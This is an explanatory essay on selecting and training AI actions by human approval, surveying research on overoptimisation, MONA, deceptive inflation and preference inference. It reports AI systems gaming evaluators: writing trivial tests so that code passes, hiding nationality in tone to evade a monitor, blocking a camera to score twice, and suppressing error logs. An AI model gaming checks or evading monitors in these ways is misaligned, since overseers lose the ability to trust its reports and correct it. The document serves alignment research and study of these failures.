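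More review activity doesn't show that reviewers understood what they approved. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. He et al. found no such increase at their company. Extra rounds might mean that reviewers understood the code well enough to object, or that they struggled to follow it and asked for explanations.

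*Who Pays the Review Cost?* notes that reading written comments recovers some of the explicit reasons for a decision. But reviewers usually write when they want something changed and tend to approve without commenting when they are satisfied, so the records probably contain far more reasons for refusing changes than for accepting them. At He and colleagues' company, half of all pull requests had human approval with no comment, which leaves no stated reason to compare with what the code does.

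## Is it safe to select actions by human approval?

A quantilizer limits the damage from an evaluator's mistakes by staying close to ordinary behaviour. A simpler design has no base distribution and takes whichever action the evaluator would rate highest. Its safety then depends mainly on the evaluator's judgement, and so on whether a strong search tends to find actions that people misjudge.

### Rating actions instead of outcomes

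In 2014 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who later worked on the backflip experiment, described an agent, Arthur, that selects actions by the approval of its overseer, Hugh. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each available action if he considered it at length, then takes the one with the highest expected rating. Hugh rates the action, not its results, and he needn't look at every action because Arthur relies on predicted ratings. Christiano called this behaviour approval-directed, in contrast to that of a goal-directed AI, which picks actions by how well they advance a goal of its own.

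Christiano expected mistakes to do less damage when an AI selects actions by human approval than when it pursues a goal. Designers who give an AI a slightly wrong goal may get a system that works against them and has a reason to hide the problem, because they would correct it. If Hugh, the human evaluator, instead stops caring and only glances at actions before rating them, Arthur, the AI, just behaves sloppily. Arthur hides nothing unless Hugh would approve of hiding it, so people should soon notice the problem and fix it.

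The drawback is that Arthur can't do much better than Hugh's judgement allows. In Christiano's chess example, Arthur plays the moves Hugh thinks are good, which may not be the good moves an ideal agent would play. An engine that uses its own ratings to choose among the moves a player would accept picks the bishop move because it stops the attack on the king. But Arthur has no reason to prefer that move to one that seems to win a pawn and doesn't stop the attack, since Hugh would rate the two alike. Some of Arthur's moves would still work for reasons Hugh had missed, but only by luck.

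Safety also depends heavily on how Hugh uses the rating scale. In another of Christiano's examples, Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh always gives the best action a 1 and everything else a 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour 0.01, so Arthur drives across. Ratings that reflect the stakes avoid this. If Hugh would give a safe crossing 1, a fatal one 0, and a detour 0.995 whether or not the bridge would collapse, the detour has the higher expected rating, 0.995 to 0.99.

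### Approval is a proxy

Christiano himself set out the main objection in *In defense of maximization*. People want good consequences, and approval is only a proxy for them. Actions with higher approval usually have better consequences, but this may not hold among the highest-rated actions, which are the ones an approval-maximiser selects. The overseer may misunderstand the top-rated action so badly that it seems impossibly good, or the action may come with an argument that exploits weaknesses in human reasoning. In an extreme case, merely viewing the proposal could compromise the overseer's computer and hand over control of the ratings.

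He gave four replies. First, rating actions leaves less room for disaster than rating outcomes, because the remaining dangers are ones such as deliberate misunderstandings and attacks on the overseer. Second, the overseer can get help from other AI systems of similar power, which could look for objections or argue for rival proposals. Third, slightly weaker systems could search beforehand for flaws in the rating process that nobody could repair once an agent had exploited them. Fourth, the agent might choose its own internal steps by approval. It would then not search for ways to fool the overseer, because the overseer wouldn't approve of such a search.

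The reply about rating actions seems to dismiss the problem too quickly. Nobody deceives the player who accepts the bishop move for the sake of a pawn, and an agent that seeks high ratings will find such moves without trying to mislead anyone. The reply about internal steps would help more, but Christiano thought the biggest open question was whether approval could organise an AI's internal behaviour. He concluded that the worry was not a "deal-breaker", though he would have preferred a system that didn't use its ingenuity to exploit its users.

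*Paul's research agenda FAQ* describes a further check. Developers would train the agent to explain its actions in as much detail as anyone asked for, audit a random sample of the explanations, and punish the agent severely for any that seemed subversive. An explanation could correct a player's mistake if the engine had chosen the bishop move to stop the attack. But if Arthur chose the move because Hugh would like it, the honest explanation would be that Hugh would like it, and Hugh would learn nothing about the king.

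### Asking today's evaluator

In 2026 Steven Byrnes tried to keep the idea of approval-directed agents without the training methods Christiano had proposed for them, which Byrnes thinks would not work very well. He started from a distinction Abram Demski drew. An AI seeking a good evaluation tomorrow could get one by brainwashing the evaluator tonight. But if today's evaluator judges the plan instead, a plan to brainwash the evaluator gets a low score.

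Byrnes thinks people already work like this when they act out of pride. In his example, Alex admires Hugh, who values honesty, and Alex has come to take pride in being honest. Alex could win Hugh's praise by tricking him, but the idea immediately feels unpleasant because Alex imagines what Hugh would think of the trick. Byrnes takes this as evidence that a generally intelligent agent can have this kind of motive.

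An AI would need to evaluate billions or trillions of plans, far too many for a person to review, so it would have to use a learned imitation of the supervisor. Byrnes asks what happens when the imitation's judgments differ from the real person's, and how either could judge a plan for future technology that uses concepts nobody has yet. A commenter added that nothing would correct the supervisor's imagined approval if it drifted away from what is good. Byrnes says he doesn't know whether the idea leads to a safe design.

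Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, used a different method to prevent tampering. At each step, their agent draws two actions independently from the same policy, carries out one and asks for approval of the other. If the action it carries out inflates the score, the inflated score goes to an unrelated action, so on average training doesn't reinforce the tampering. Their proof assumes that tampering changes every score by the same amount. In a 3D simulation, standard agents learned to tamper, while the decoupled agents avoided it and still did the task well.

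Both ideas protect the evaluator's judgement from corruption, but neither improves it. Uesato and colleagues assume that the user knows the environment well enough to give accurate approval, and their experiments used an artificial signal that was accurate by construction.

### Why rare errors may not stay rare

Suppose an approval score equals an action's true value plus an independent error, and that both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. An action that scores 3 then has an expected value of 1.5. Value and error vary equally, so on average each contributes half of a high score. More generally,

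expected value = score × (variance of value)/(variance of value + variance of error).

An evaluator can overrate nearly all the actions they like best and still choose good ones. Only about 7% of ordinary actions have an error of 1.5 or more, but half of the actions that score 3 do, so selecting for high scores makes large errors common. Even so, an action that scores 3 has less than a 2% chance of being worse than average.

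The safety of selecting actions by human approval depends on large errors being about as rare as large values. Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed if the chance of an extreme result shrinks more slowly than any exponential. When two independent heavy-tailed quantities have a large sum, one is usually extreme and the other ordinary. If an action's approval score is the sum of its value and the evaluator's error, a very high score may therefore come from a large error and an ordinary value. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that if an AI accepts only actions that score above a threshold, and the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than the value, then the expected value of the accepted actions falls back to that of an unselected action as the threshold rises. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure when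 it becomes a target.

This can happen even when the evaluator makes very few errors. In a made-up example, true values again have mean 0 and variance 1, and the evaluator scores 99% of actions exactly right. They overrate the other 1% by at least one point, and the chance that such an overestimate exceeds x points is 1/x², so one in a hundred of these overrated actions gets at least 10 points too many.

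| Lowest score accepted | Average true value, normal errors | Average true value, rare large errors | Share overrated, rare large errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 4% |
| 2 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 15% |
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 56% |
| 6 | 3.2 | 0.4 | Nearly all |
| 10 | 5.1 | 0.2 | Nearly all |

The evaluator with rare errors is the better guide under weak selection but is useless under strong selection, even though their error rate on ordinary actions stays at 1%. On average, it takes only about 3,300 random draws to find an action that they score 6 or more, and they score almost every such action that high by mistake.

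In this example, strong selection does no worse than choosing at random. It could do worse if the evaluator's largest errors were on harmful actions. The theorem doesn't cover that case because it assumes that error and value are independent, and Kwa and colleagues say this assumption seems not to hold in practice.

Developers commonly restrain a model trained on approval by penalising its divergence from the base model. Kwa and colleagues proved that if the scores are heavy-tailed, some policies reach an arbitrarily high average score with almost no divergence, so the penalty may not help. Suppose the base model takes an action with a probability of one in a trillion, the action scores a million, and the trained model learns to take it one time in a thousand. The action is now a billion times as likely, which adds 1,000 to the average score but only about 0.02 to the divergence. A 1% quantilizer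 could make it at most 100 times as likely.

Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models and found scores broadly consistent with light tails, though one set of results was ambiguous. They also searched for text strings with extreme scores, but the strings they found were so improbable under the base model that producing them would have required a large divergence from it for very little reward. These results are mildly reassuring, but both models were small, and the researchers measured the tails of the scores rather than of the errors. They warn that future sources of reward could have heavier tails.

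### How far does more selection help?

Researchers can't measure how optimisation affects true quality without knowing the true quality. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore used a "gold-standard" reward model in place of the human. They trained proxy reward models on its labels, selected outputs by proxy score, and scored those outputs with the gold model. The gold score rose at first but fell with too much optimisation. They called this overoptimisation and found it with both best-of-n and reinforcement learning, though reinforcement learning needed more divergence from the initial policy to produce it. Larger policies gained less from optimisation but showed a similar gap between proxy and gold scores.

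Dropping the reward model doesn't avoid the problem. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, studied methods that train a model directly on preferences. They measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers, and found that a formula from the earlier work fitted well:

gain = d(α − β log d),

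where d is the square root of the divergence from the starting model and α and β are constants fitted to the data. The gain peaks when log d = α/β − 1 and returns to zero when log d = α/β. Whatever the constants, a model that goes about 2.7 times as far as the best value of d has lost everything it gained.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) tested how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. The experiment used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. It then ran best-of-n on 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192. The highest gold score at each data size grew roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. The pattern also held for noisy judgements, including a dataset in which about a third of the labels differed from the gold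 model's ranking. For the smallest proxy, growth with log M fitted about as well, so the exact formula is less certain than the slow growth.

If the peak were exactly proportional to √(log M), 500 times as much data would raise it by about 40% over the range they tested. Aouad and colleagues also derived an upper limit on the gain for a simplified model with normally distributed rewards:

gain ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

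Here σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, K is the allowed divergence, and p is the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation can't raise the limit. If p is 1%, that happens at about best-of-34 with 600 comparisons and at about best-of-16,000 with 300,000 comparisons. The right strength of selection therefore depends on how much developers know about people's preferences.

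In these experiments, the model that stands in for the human is right by definition. The results show how far predicted approval can differ from actual approval, and more comparisons narrow that gap. But human evaluators can also be wrong about what is good, as Wen and colleagues' participants often were, and a reward model that predicted their verdicts perfectly would reproduce their errors. A curve measured against another model therefore can't establish a safe value of n for human judgement.

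In theory, the results could be worse than a lost gain. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) sets out conditions under which a sufficiently capable AI that pursues a fixed objective about outcomes tends to cause a catastrophe, while simple or random behaviour is safe. Under the same conditions, limiting the AI's capabilities by the right amount averts the catastrophe and still produces valuable outcomes. According to the paper, these results apply to any objective that current industrial training produces. It is less clear whether they apply to Christiano's Arthur, because Hugh rates actions instead of outcomes and can revise his ratings.

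### An AI that wants high marks

In 2022 the alignment researcher Alex Turner argued that developers shouldn't try to build an AI that aims at good evaluations. He imagined a mother who can choose whether her son will care about working hard or about doing whatever she would evaluate as working hard. If he cares about her evaluations, he gains by fooling her, and the cleverer he is, the more ways he will find to do it. If he cares about working hard, he may choose a poor way to study, but he gains nothing from her mistakes.

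Turner criticizes designs in which an actor proposes plans and a grader scores them. If the actor optimizes only for a high grade, it is searching for the grader's errors, whatever the grade is supposed to measure. Improving the grader helps only if the actor can't find the errors that remain. Turner's personal estimates were about a 95% chance that developers will fail to train a grader that is secure against an equally intelligent actor, and a 90% chance even if the grader is reasonably smarter.

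Turner thought approval-directed agents were among the designs to abandon, but acknowledged that the danger depends on how many actions they can choose from. A chess player chooses from about 30 moves, so a mistaken judgement can promote only one of those. Turner expected serious trouble once an action could be a three-paragraph description in English. If the description had 200 words, with only ten plausible choices for each, the evaluator would have to be reliable over 10²⁰⁰ proposals.

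One reader objected that the argument was too broad, because maximising a grader's score is harmless if the grader gives full marks for sitting in a chair and chewing gum in one exact way and zero for everything else. Turner agreed and narrowed the claim to plans that people could not have specified themselves. Most of the reasons for wanting an AI more capable than its evaluator involve such plans.

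Christiano's proposals answer part of the argument. An overseer with capable AI assistants is harder to fool, and an agent whose internal steps also need approval might never look for the overseer's errors. Turner rejected extra graders as a patch on a bad design. They disagree about whether exposing a flaw in a proposal is easier than hiding one. The over-optimisation experiments don't test this, because their graders had no assistants.

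Another reply is to search less. Turner says his warning doesn't apply to someone who thinks of a few plans and picks the one that feels best. Best-of-n with a small n is similar, and it can multiply the chance of any harmful action by at most n. His argument is also about what an AI wants after training. Using ratings as a training signal doesn't necessarily produce an AI that cares about ratings, just as the mother might use praise to raise a son who cares about the work. But Turner had only an early proposal for how to reliably train an AI to care about the work instead of the ratings.

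### Optimising one step at a time

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a training method that keeps the evaluator but removes some of the AI's reasons to exploit them. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for the rewards that follow it, so an agent can learn a long plan that nobody understands as long as the plan pays off. Under MONA, an action gets credit only for

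its immediate reward + the overseer's approval.

The approval is the overseer's forecast of how useful an action will be later, and it must not depend on the action's actual effects. Farquhar and colleagues proved that an agent that selects actions by this approval has an incentive to influence its current rating but not its later states or rewards, so it gains nothing by setting up a later deception.

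MONA was tested in three environments. In one, a language model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then a program, which was scored by running those tests. Another model checked that the tests were valid and correct, but not that they covered the problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct but trivial to pass, sometimes with the same answer for every test. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. The model trained with MONA had a lower measured reward but wrote better programs.

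In the loan environment, a model first rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct answer, while cash flow did so 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinarily trained model learned to convey nationality through its tone, describing an English applicant's finances more negatively than those of an otherwise identical Welsh applicant. Under MONA, changing the nationality did not affect performance, and the model scored about as well as it could without that information.

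The monitor may have contributed little. When the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, the ordinarily trained model still didn't mention nationality and hid the information in its tone. The researchers suspect the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training.

The remaining environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid on which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in, but an agent that blocks the camera can push in a second box and score twice. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to do this, but the MONA agent didn't. Adding errors to the overseer's forecasts made the agent less likely to complete the task. Even with large errors, the researchers could find a planning horizon long enough for good performance and short enough to avoid the hack.

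*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), a follow-up by an independent researcher, tested MONA with approval from a classifier trained on examples instead of perfect approval. Heath first confirmed from the published data that ordinary training produced the hack 91.5% of the time, while MONA with perfect approval produced it 0% of the time and the intended behaviour 99.9% of the time. With the classifier, the best version never produced the hack in testing, but it produced the intended behaviour only 11.9% of the time.

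Heath trained these agents for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and attributes the poor result to too little training. The short training also makes the absence of hacking weak evidence of safety, because an agent that mostly fails to push one box into a hole is unlikely to carry out a hack that requires two boxes.

### Which happy surprises would MONA give up?

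Even when MONA works, it doesn't reward strategies that people can't understand, whether they are disastrous or excellent. When AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, its 37th move in the second game looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say such a move would be difficult, if not impossible, to learn under MONA, because an overseer would not have foreseen its value. Because of this drawback, the researchers did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose risks they considered limited.

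An overseer can approve an action for a benefit it doesn't have. Suppose a chess player overseeing an agent approves a bishop move because they expect it to win a pawn. The agent learns the move, and if it works because it blocks an attack, the player still benefits in a way they didn't expect. So although MONA gives up good moves in which the overseer sees no merit, it keeps good moves that the overseer approves for the wrong reason.

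Training on approval can also reinforce harmful actions when the evaluator sees a benefit that isn't there. Suppose a chess player approves 100 bishop moves because each seems to win a pawn. None of them does, but 70 help for some other reason and 30 lose the game. An agent trained on results would learn to avoid the 30 losing moves if it could tell them apart from the rest. A MONA agent is trained on the player's approval, which is the same for all 100 moves, so it has no reason to avoid the losing ones even if it could recognise them.

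Letting overseers see how actions turn out before they rate them weakens the protection, even though it is the obvious correction. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in the loan environment by having a fixed copy of the model make the decision and basing approval on the result. The agent again learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summary, because the fixed copy responded to the tone.

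MONA also doesn't prevent deception within a single step. A chatbot can still learn to tell users what they want to hear, and a program can still contain the expected answers to known tests instead of solving the problem. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise developers to make each step no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately. But even the smallest steps can be misjudged, as when the chess player gets the bishop move wrong.

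They also consider having someone more capable make the forecasts, such as a prediction market, where traders bet on how well an action will turn out. In the loan environment, traders might notice the nationality hidden in a summary, realise it will lead to a high score, and bid up the price. The forecast would be correct, but an overseer who relied on it would approve the summary without knowing that it scored well because it included the nationality, the one fact it was supposed to leave out.

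## What does an AI learn from approval given for the wrong reasons?

Training on approval teaches an AI to repeat whatever earned the approval. If the evaluator approved a good action because of a feature that didn't make it good, the AI can learn to produce that feature instead of good actions, even though the verdict was correct.

### Clear explanations and rare inputs

In a hypothetical example, an evaluator judges 100 programs, each with an explanation. A program is good if it handles rare inputs, such as an empty file or a date in a leap year. The evaluator doesn't test for this, and approves the programs with clear explanations. The two features coincide in 90 of the 100 cases, because careful programmers tend to handle rare inputs and write clear explanations.

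| | Handles rare inputs | Fails on rare inputs |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear explanation, approved** | 45 | 5 |
| **Unclear explanation, refused** | 5 | 45 |

The evaluator's verdicts are correct 90% of the time, but all 45 correct approvals were given for the wrong reasons. A reward model trained on the 100 verdicts could learn to reward clarity, which matches all of them, or the handling of rare inputs, which matches 90. If the model includes a 10% chance that a person answers at random, as Christiano and colleagues' did, the ten verdicts that don't match the handling of rare inputs favour clarity by about 6 trillion to one. More verdicts from the same evaluator would only strengthen the conclusion that the evaluator judges by clarity, which is correct.

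A little selection for clarity helps, because 90% of the programs with clear explanations handle rare inputs, compared with half of all programs. Developers who checked at this stage would see a large improvement. But suppose further training teaches the AI to explain any program clearly, without improving its code. The evaluator now approves every program, and only half of them handle rare inputs. More training could push the share below half, because there is less to explain in a program that ignores rare inputs. This is over-optimisation of a learned score, even though the reward model predicts the evaluator's approval perfectly.

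An evaluator who had tested for rare inputs would have given the same verdicts on 90 of the programs and different verdicts on the ten that had only one of the two features. The AI would have learned from those ten to handle rare inputs. If the two features had coincided in all 100 programs, the AI could not have learned from the verdicts which one mattered.

In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of coincidence with simulated robot arms. An artificial evaluator always preferred the arm to pick up the larger of two cubes, which was red throughout training. A reward model that learned from images ranked 83% of new pairs correctly when the larger cube was red, but only 17% after the researchers swapped the colours. In a version without images, increasing the data from 200 to 2,000 comparisons per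 task barely helped the standard methods.

Their remedy is to collect a reason with each preference, such as "the cube is larger". The method splits its representation of the robot's behaviour into a part that corresponds to the stated reason and a remainder. It trains the reward model to attribute the preference to the first part and to treat the remainder as about equal in both options. With images and two training tasks, accuracy on the picking task after the colour swap rose from 17% to 71%. Gains were smaller in some other tests, and on one task the method did slightly worse than the alternatives.

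Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the reasons are reliable. The code evaluator would say "the explanation is clear", and the method would treat the handling of rare inputs as part of the remainder, which should make no difference. The method would do better if the evaluator said "I expect this to handle rare inputs". That belief would be false for five of the 50 approved programs, but it would at least direct the AI to the right feature.

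Some methods for language models instead separate the features that determine an answer's quality from those that only accompany it. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) aims for a reward that stays the same if a mathematical solution gets longer but no better. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) uses a language model to write versions of an answer that differ in one feature that matters, such as factual accuracy. Either approach could correct a reward model that had confused length with quality. In the code example, however, somebody has to know that clarity doesn't make a program reliable, and the evaluator would probably list clarity as a feature that matters.

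### Scoring a belief about what happened

Perhaps the code evaluator values clarity only as a sign of careful work. Lang, Foote and colleagues analyse such evaluators, who see only part of what an AI did, in *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024). The evaluator forms a belief about the rest and scores the AI's behaviour by its expected value under that belief. Standard training treats the score as a judgement of what actually happened, so it favours whatever looks best to the evaluator.

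In one published example, an AI installs software and the evaluator reads the log. The AI can add a command that hides error messages, so an empty log might mean that the AI attempted nothing or that it hid a failure. Suppose that attempting nothing is worth 0 points, a visible failure −5, and a hidden failure −6 because it is harder to repair. An evaluator who thinks there is a 10% chance that an empty log means a hidden failure gives it a score of −0.6. Hiding a failure therefore raises the evaluator's score by 4.4 points but makes the real result 1 point worse. It would lower the score only if the evaluator were more than 83% sure that an empty log meant a hidden failure.

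Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. It occurs when the evaluator, on average, overestimates the value of the AI's behaviour by more than they would overestimate the truly best behaviour, and also rates it more highly. Overjustification is a different fault, in which the AI gives up real value so that the evaluator underestimates its behaviour by less than they would underestimate the best behaviour. In another installation example, a successful installation normally leaves no message, and a suspicious evaluator takes the silence to mean that the AI skipped the job. The AI learns to print a long log that the evaluator would rather not read.

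Scott Emmons, a co-author, gave a household example of each when Filan interviewed him in *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*. Deceptive inflation is like a child sweeping the dirt under the couch because they want to go out and play. Overjustification is like a child repeatedly carrying the broom past the television so that their parents see it. Emmons explained that the definitions don't require the AI to understand what the evaluator believes, because trial and error can lead it to the same behaviour.

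Lang and colleagues proved that at least one of these faults, deceptive inflation or overjustification, must occur if what the evaluator sees depends only on what happened, training produces behaviour that looks best but isn't, and the truly best behaviour doesn't look best. Suppose the best behaviour is worth 10 points but looks worth 8, while the learned behaviour is worth 7 but looks worth 9. The evaluator's average error goes from 2 points too low to 2 points too high, which can only happen if overestimates grow or underestimates shrink. Because the learned behaviour looks better but is worth less, growing overestimates count as deceptive inflation and shrinking underestimates count as overjustification.

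These definitions cover errors in the score, so they can miss an error in the reason for it. In the chess example, the player might think the bishop move is worth a pawn because it wins one, when its real value comes from blocking the attack on the king and happens to be the same. The score is then right, so under these definitions the player has made no error. The mistake affects the score only when a similar move threatens a pawn and blocks nothing.

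### Working back from beliefs to values

If developers know what an evaluator believed, they can attribute the approval to that belief instead of to what the evaluator saw. Suppose the code evaluator gives r points to a program that handles rare inputs and c points to clarity for its own sake. The evaluator thinks the program has a 90% chance of handling rare inputs after reading a clear explanation, and a 10% chance after reading an unclear one. A program with a clear explanation then scores 0.9r + c, and one with an unclear explanation scores 0.1r.

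Suppose the clear program scores 8 points more. A learner that ignores beliefs will conclude that clarity is worth 8 points. A learner that takes them into account knows only that

0.8r + c = 8.

This is true if handling rare inputs is worth 10 points and clarity is worth nothing, but it is also true if clarity is worth 8 points and handling rare inputs is worth nothing. The evaluator's answers will fit both sets of values, however many clear and unclear programs the evaluator compares.

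A different kind of observation can settle it. Suppose the evaluator sees a clearly explained program fail a test on rare inputs, and scores it 9 points lower than a clear program without a test result. The failed program scores only c, so the 9-point difference equals 0.9r. This means handling rare inputs is worth 10 points and clarity is worth nothing, even though the evaluator had previously looked only at clarity.

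Lang and colleagues use the term "ambiguity" for what a person's choices leave undetermined about their values. It consists of all the changes to those values that would leave every choice the same, given the person's beliefs. If there is no ambiguity, unlimited comparisons determine the value of everything the AI might do, up to a constant that doesn't affect which behaviour is best. They also proved that, in this case, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values.

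The error is smaller when the evaluator saw something surprising, because a surprising observation reveals more about what they care about. Suppose the developers assume that the evaluator's confidence after a clear explanation was 85% instead of 90%. Using the failed test, they get r ≈ 10.6, which is close. A passed test would raise the score by only 1 point, because the evaluator already expected the program to pass. If the developers had used that test, the same mistake would give r ≈ 6.7 and c = 3, so the AI would wrongly value clarity for its own sake.

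Some ambiguity can remain even if the developers know exactly what the evaluator believes. In the example with hidden error messages, a successful installation looks the same whether or not the AI used the command that would have hidden an error. The evaluator's choices therefore reveal only the average value of the two cases, weighted by how likely the evaluator thinks each one is. An AI could infer that success with the hiding command is enormously valuable, and the feedback would not rule this out.

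Lang and colleagues tested belief modelling in four versions of their installation examples, using an artificial evaluator whose beliefs they knew. Standard training never found the best behaviour, while training that took the beliefs into account found it in three of the four. Ambiguity in the feedback explains the failure in the fourth. The researchers attributed one of the three successes to luck, because their theory predicted ambiguity there too. Knowing an evaluator's beliefs doesn't guarantee an improvement, since they also constructed a case in which some values that fit the feedback would lead to worse behaviour than standard training does.

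With real people, developers would have to estimate the evaluator's beliefs. Lang and colleagues point out that nobody forms beliefs about every detail of a complex environment, so they suggest modelling what people expect of the features they care about. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) shows that the model of the evaluator need not be exact. It only has to "cover" the true model, meaning that it can represent both the person's real values and the scores they give based on what they see. If a covering model leaves no ambiguity, developers can infer the true values without knowing the exact beliefs.

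A more flexible model of the evaluator is more likely to include the truth, but it may also leave more ambiguity. The code evaluator might think about rare inputs in general, or might worry about empty files and ignore leap years. A model with separate values and beliefs for each kind of input would allow for both possibilities, but it has more unknowns, so the evaluator would have to see more kinds of test result to resolve them.

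People's beliefs about the AI's ability can also mislead a learner. If it didn't know which video Dandekar and colleagues had shown each person, it might conclude that those who had watched a car crash cared more about safety. Dandekar and colleagues mention a method by Gong and Zhang that tries to infer people's values together with their mistaken beliefs about how the world works. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) treats a person's beliefs and goals as part of a hidden state that the AI has to estimate. This may make the learned reward more accurate, depending on the quality of the estimates and the preference data available.

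### Wanting something else, or making a mistake?

A person's choice depends on both their values and their mistakes, and many combinations of the two can lead to the same choice. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) split a person into a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner includes all of the person's skill, biases and oversights. Armstrong and Mindermann asked whether an AI that knew exactly what a person would do in every situation could recover the reward function.

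It can't without further assumptions. For any reward function at all, some planner produces the observed behaviour, if only one that ignores the reward function and lists what the person does. Suppose a chess player attacks a pawn and gets checkmated. At least four accounts fit every move that the player would ever make:

- The player wants to win and overlooked the checkmate.
- The player wants to make exactly these moves, and succeeds perfectly.
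- The player wants nothing and moves by habit.
- The player wants to lose, and always chooses the moves that someone trying to win with the same oversights would choose.

Choosing the simplest of the rival explanations, as scientists usually do, doesn't help here. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. The explanations that the player wants exactly these moves and that the player wants nothing are both about as simple as any can be, because they need little more than a description of the player's behaviour. The explanation that the player wants to lose is about as simple as the one that the player wants to win, because it only reverses the reward and the way the planner uses it.

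The sensible account is probably longer than the two simplest, because it must record how strong each of the player's biases is and when it operates. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this informally and label it a conjecture. The comparisons of length also assume a reasonable programming language, since an oddly designed one could make any chosen account short.

Asking the player what they wanted doesn't solve the problem in principle, because the answer is also behaviour. In practice we would believe a player who said they were trying to win, and we would be right to, but we would be relying on assumptions about people that didn't come from observing this player. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. They note that people often agree about each other's mistakes, so people must share some of these assumptions, and they hope that a small set will be enough.

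Lang and colleagues' belief modelling already includes such an assumption, that people tend to choose what they believe is more valuable. This rules out the player who wants to lose. The code evaluator's values could be calculated from two equations only because the beliefs were given and the scores depended on them in a known way.

Kosoy suggested treating the user as a good judge who lacks some of the AI's information. Steiner accepted this model as an improvement, but said he wouldn't want an AI to use it to infer his values. He gave no reason in the exchange, but Armstrong and Mindermann's result suggests one. The model is a normative assumption, and an AI that relied on it would have to attribute all of a person's mistakes to missing information, so it would interpret any mistake with another cause as a preference.

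The model works well for the bishop move, where the player would judge correctly if they knew about the trap. It works less well for an experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. The people weren't missing any fact about the goods. The model also works less well for Anthropic's testers, who refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on. It is more likely that they had stopped reading than that they had come to mind the danger less, which would be the model's explanation if taken literally.

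An AI could allow for tiredness as well as missing facts, but each extra kind of error it allows for gives it another way to dismiss what a person says. If the code evaluator wants clear explanations because other people have to maintain the code, an AI that treated this preference as a mistake would wrongly override it.

### What repeated surprises teach the evaluator

The evaluator also learns from experience. Suppose they approve 50 of an AI's actions, and each turns out well for a reason they hadn't foreseen. They might conclude that the AI shares their goals, when its goals may only have coincided with theirs so far. For example, a chess engine designed only to win may play the opening its user wants to practise until it reaches a position where abandoning that opening would improve its chances.

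How far the 50 surprises should move the evaluator depends on how likely they are under each explanation. Suppose an action turns out well 99% of the time if the AI shares the evaluator's aims, and 98% of the time if their aims merely coincide in situations like these. If the results are independent, 50 good ones are (0.99/0.98)⁵⁰, or about 1.7, times as likely under shared aims. An evaluator who started out thinking the two explanations equally likely should now think shared aims about 62% likely. If the two success rates were equal, the probability would stay at 50%.

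The 50 surprises are strong evidence against some other explanations. Suppose the AI's aims conflicted with the evaluator's in one action out of five, and each conflict led to a bad result. Then 50 good results in a row would be very unlikely, and seeing them would favour shared aims over this explanation by more than 40,000 to one. So the evaluator has good reason to expect the next similar action to go well, but little reason to expect the same in a situation where their aims conflict.

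Evaluators could learn more from a single trial in a situation where the AI's aims might differ from theirs than from all 50 surprises. If an AI with shared aims would do the right thing there 99% of the time, and one whose aims merely coincide with theirs would do it 10% of the time, one good result would raise the probability of shared aims from 50% to about 91%. The evaluators would have to know where the aims might differ and recognise the right result, and the AI would have to behave as it does when nobody is testing it.

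Evaluators should also trust their own reasons less after a happy surprise, because it shows that a reason was wrong. They miss this correction if they never find out why the action worked. A chess player who wins 50 games without noticing what the approved moves really did may be very sure of a false rule about pawns, and will more readily approve the next move that fits it.

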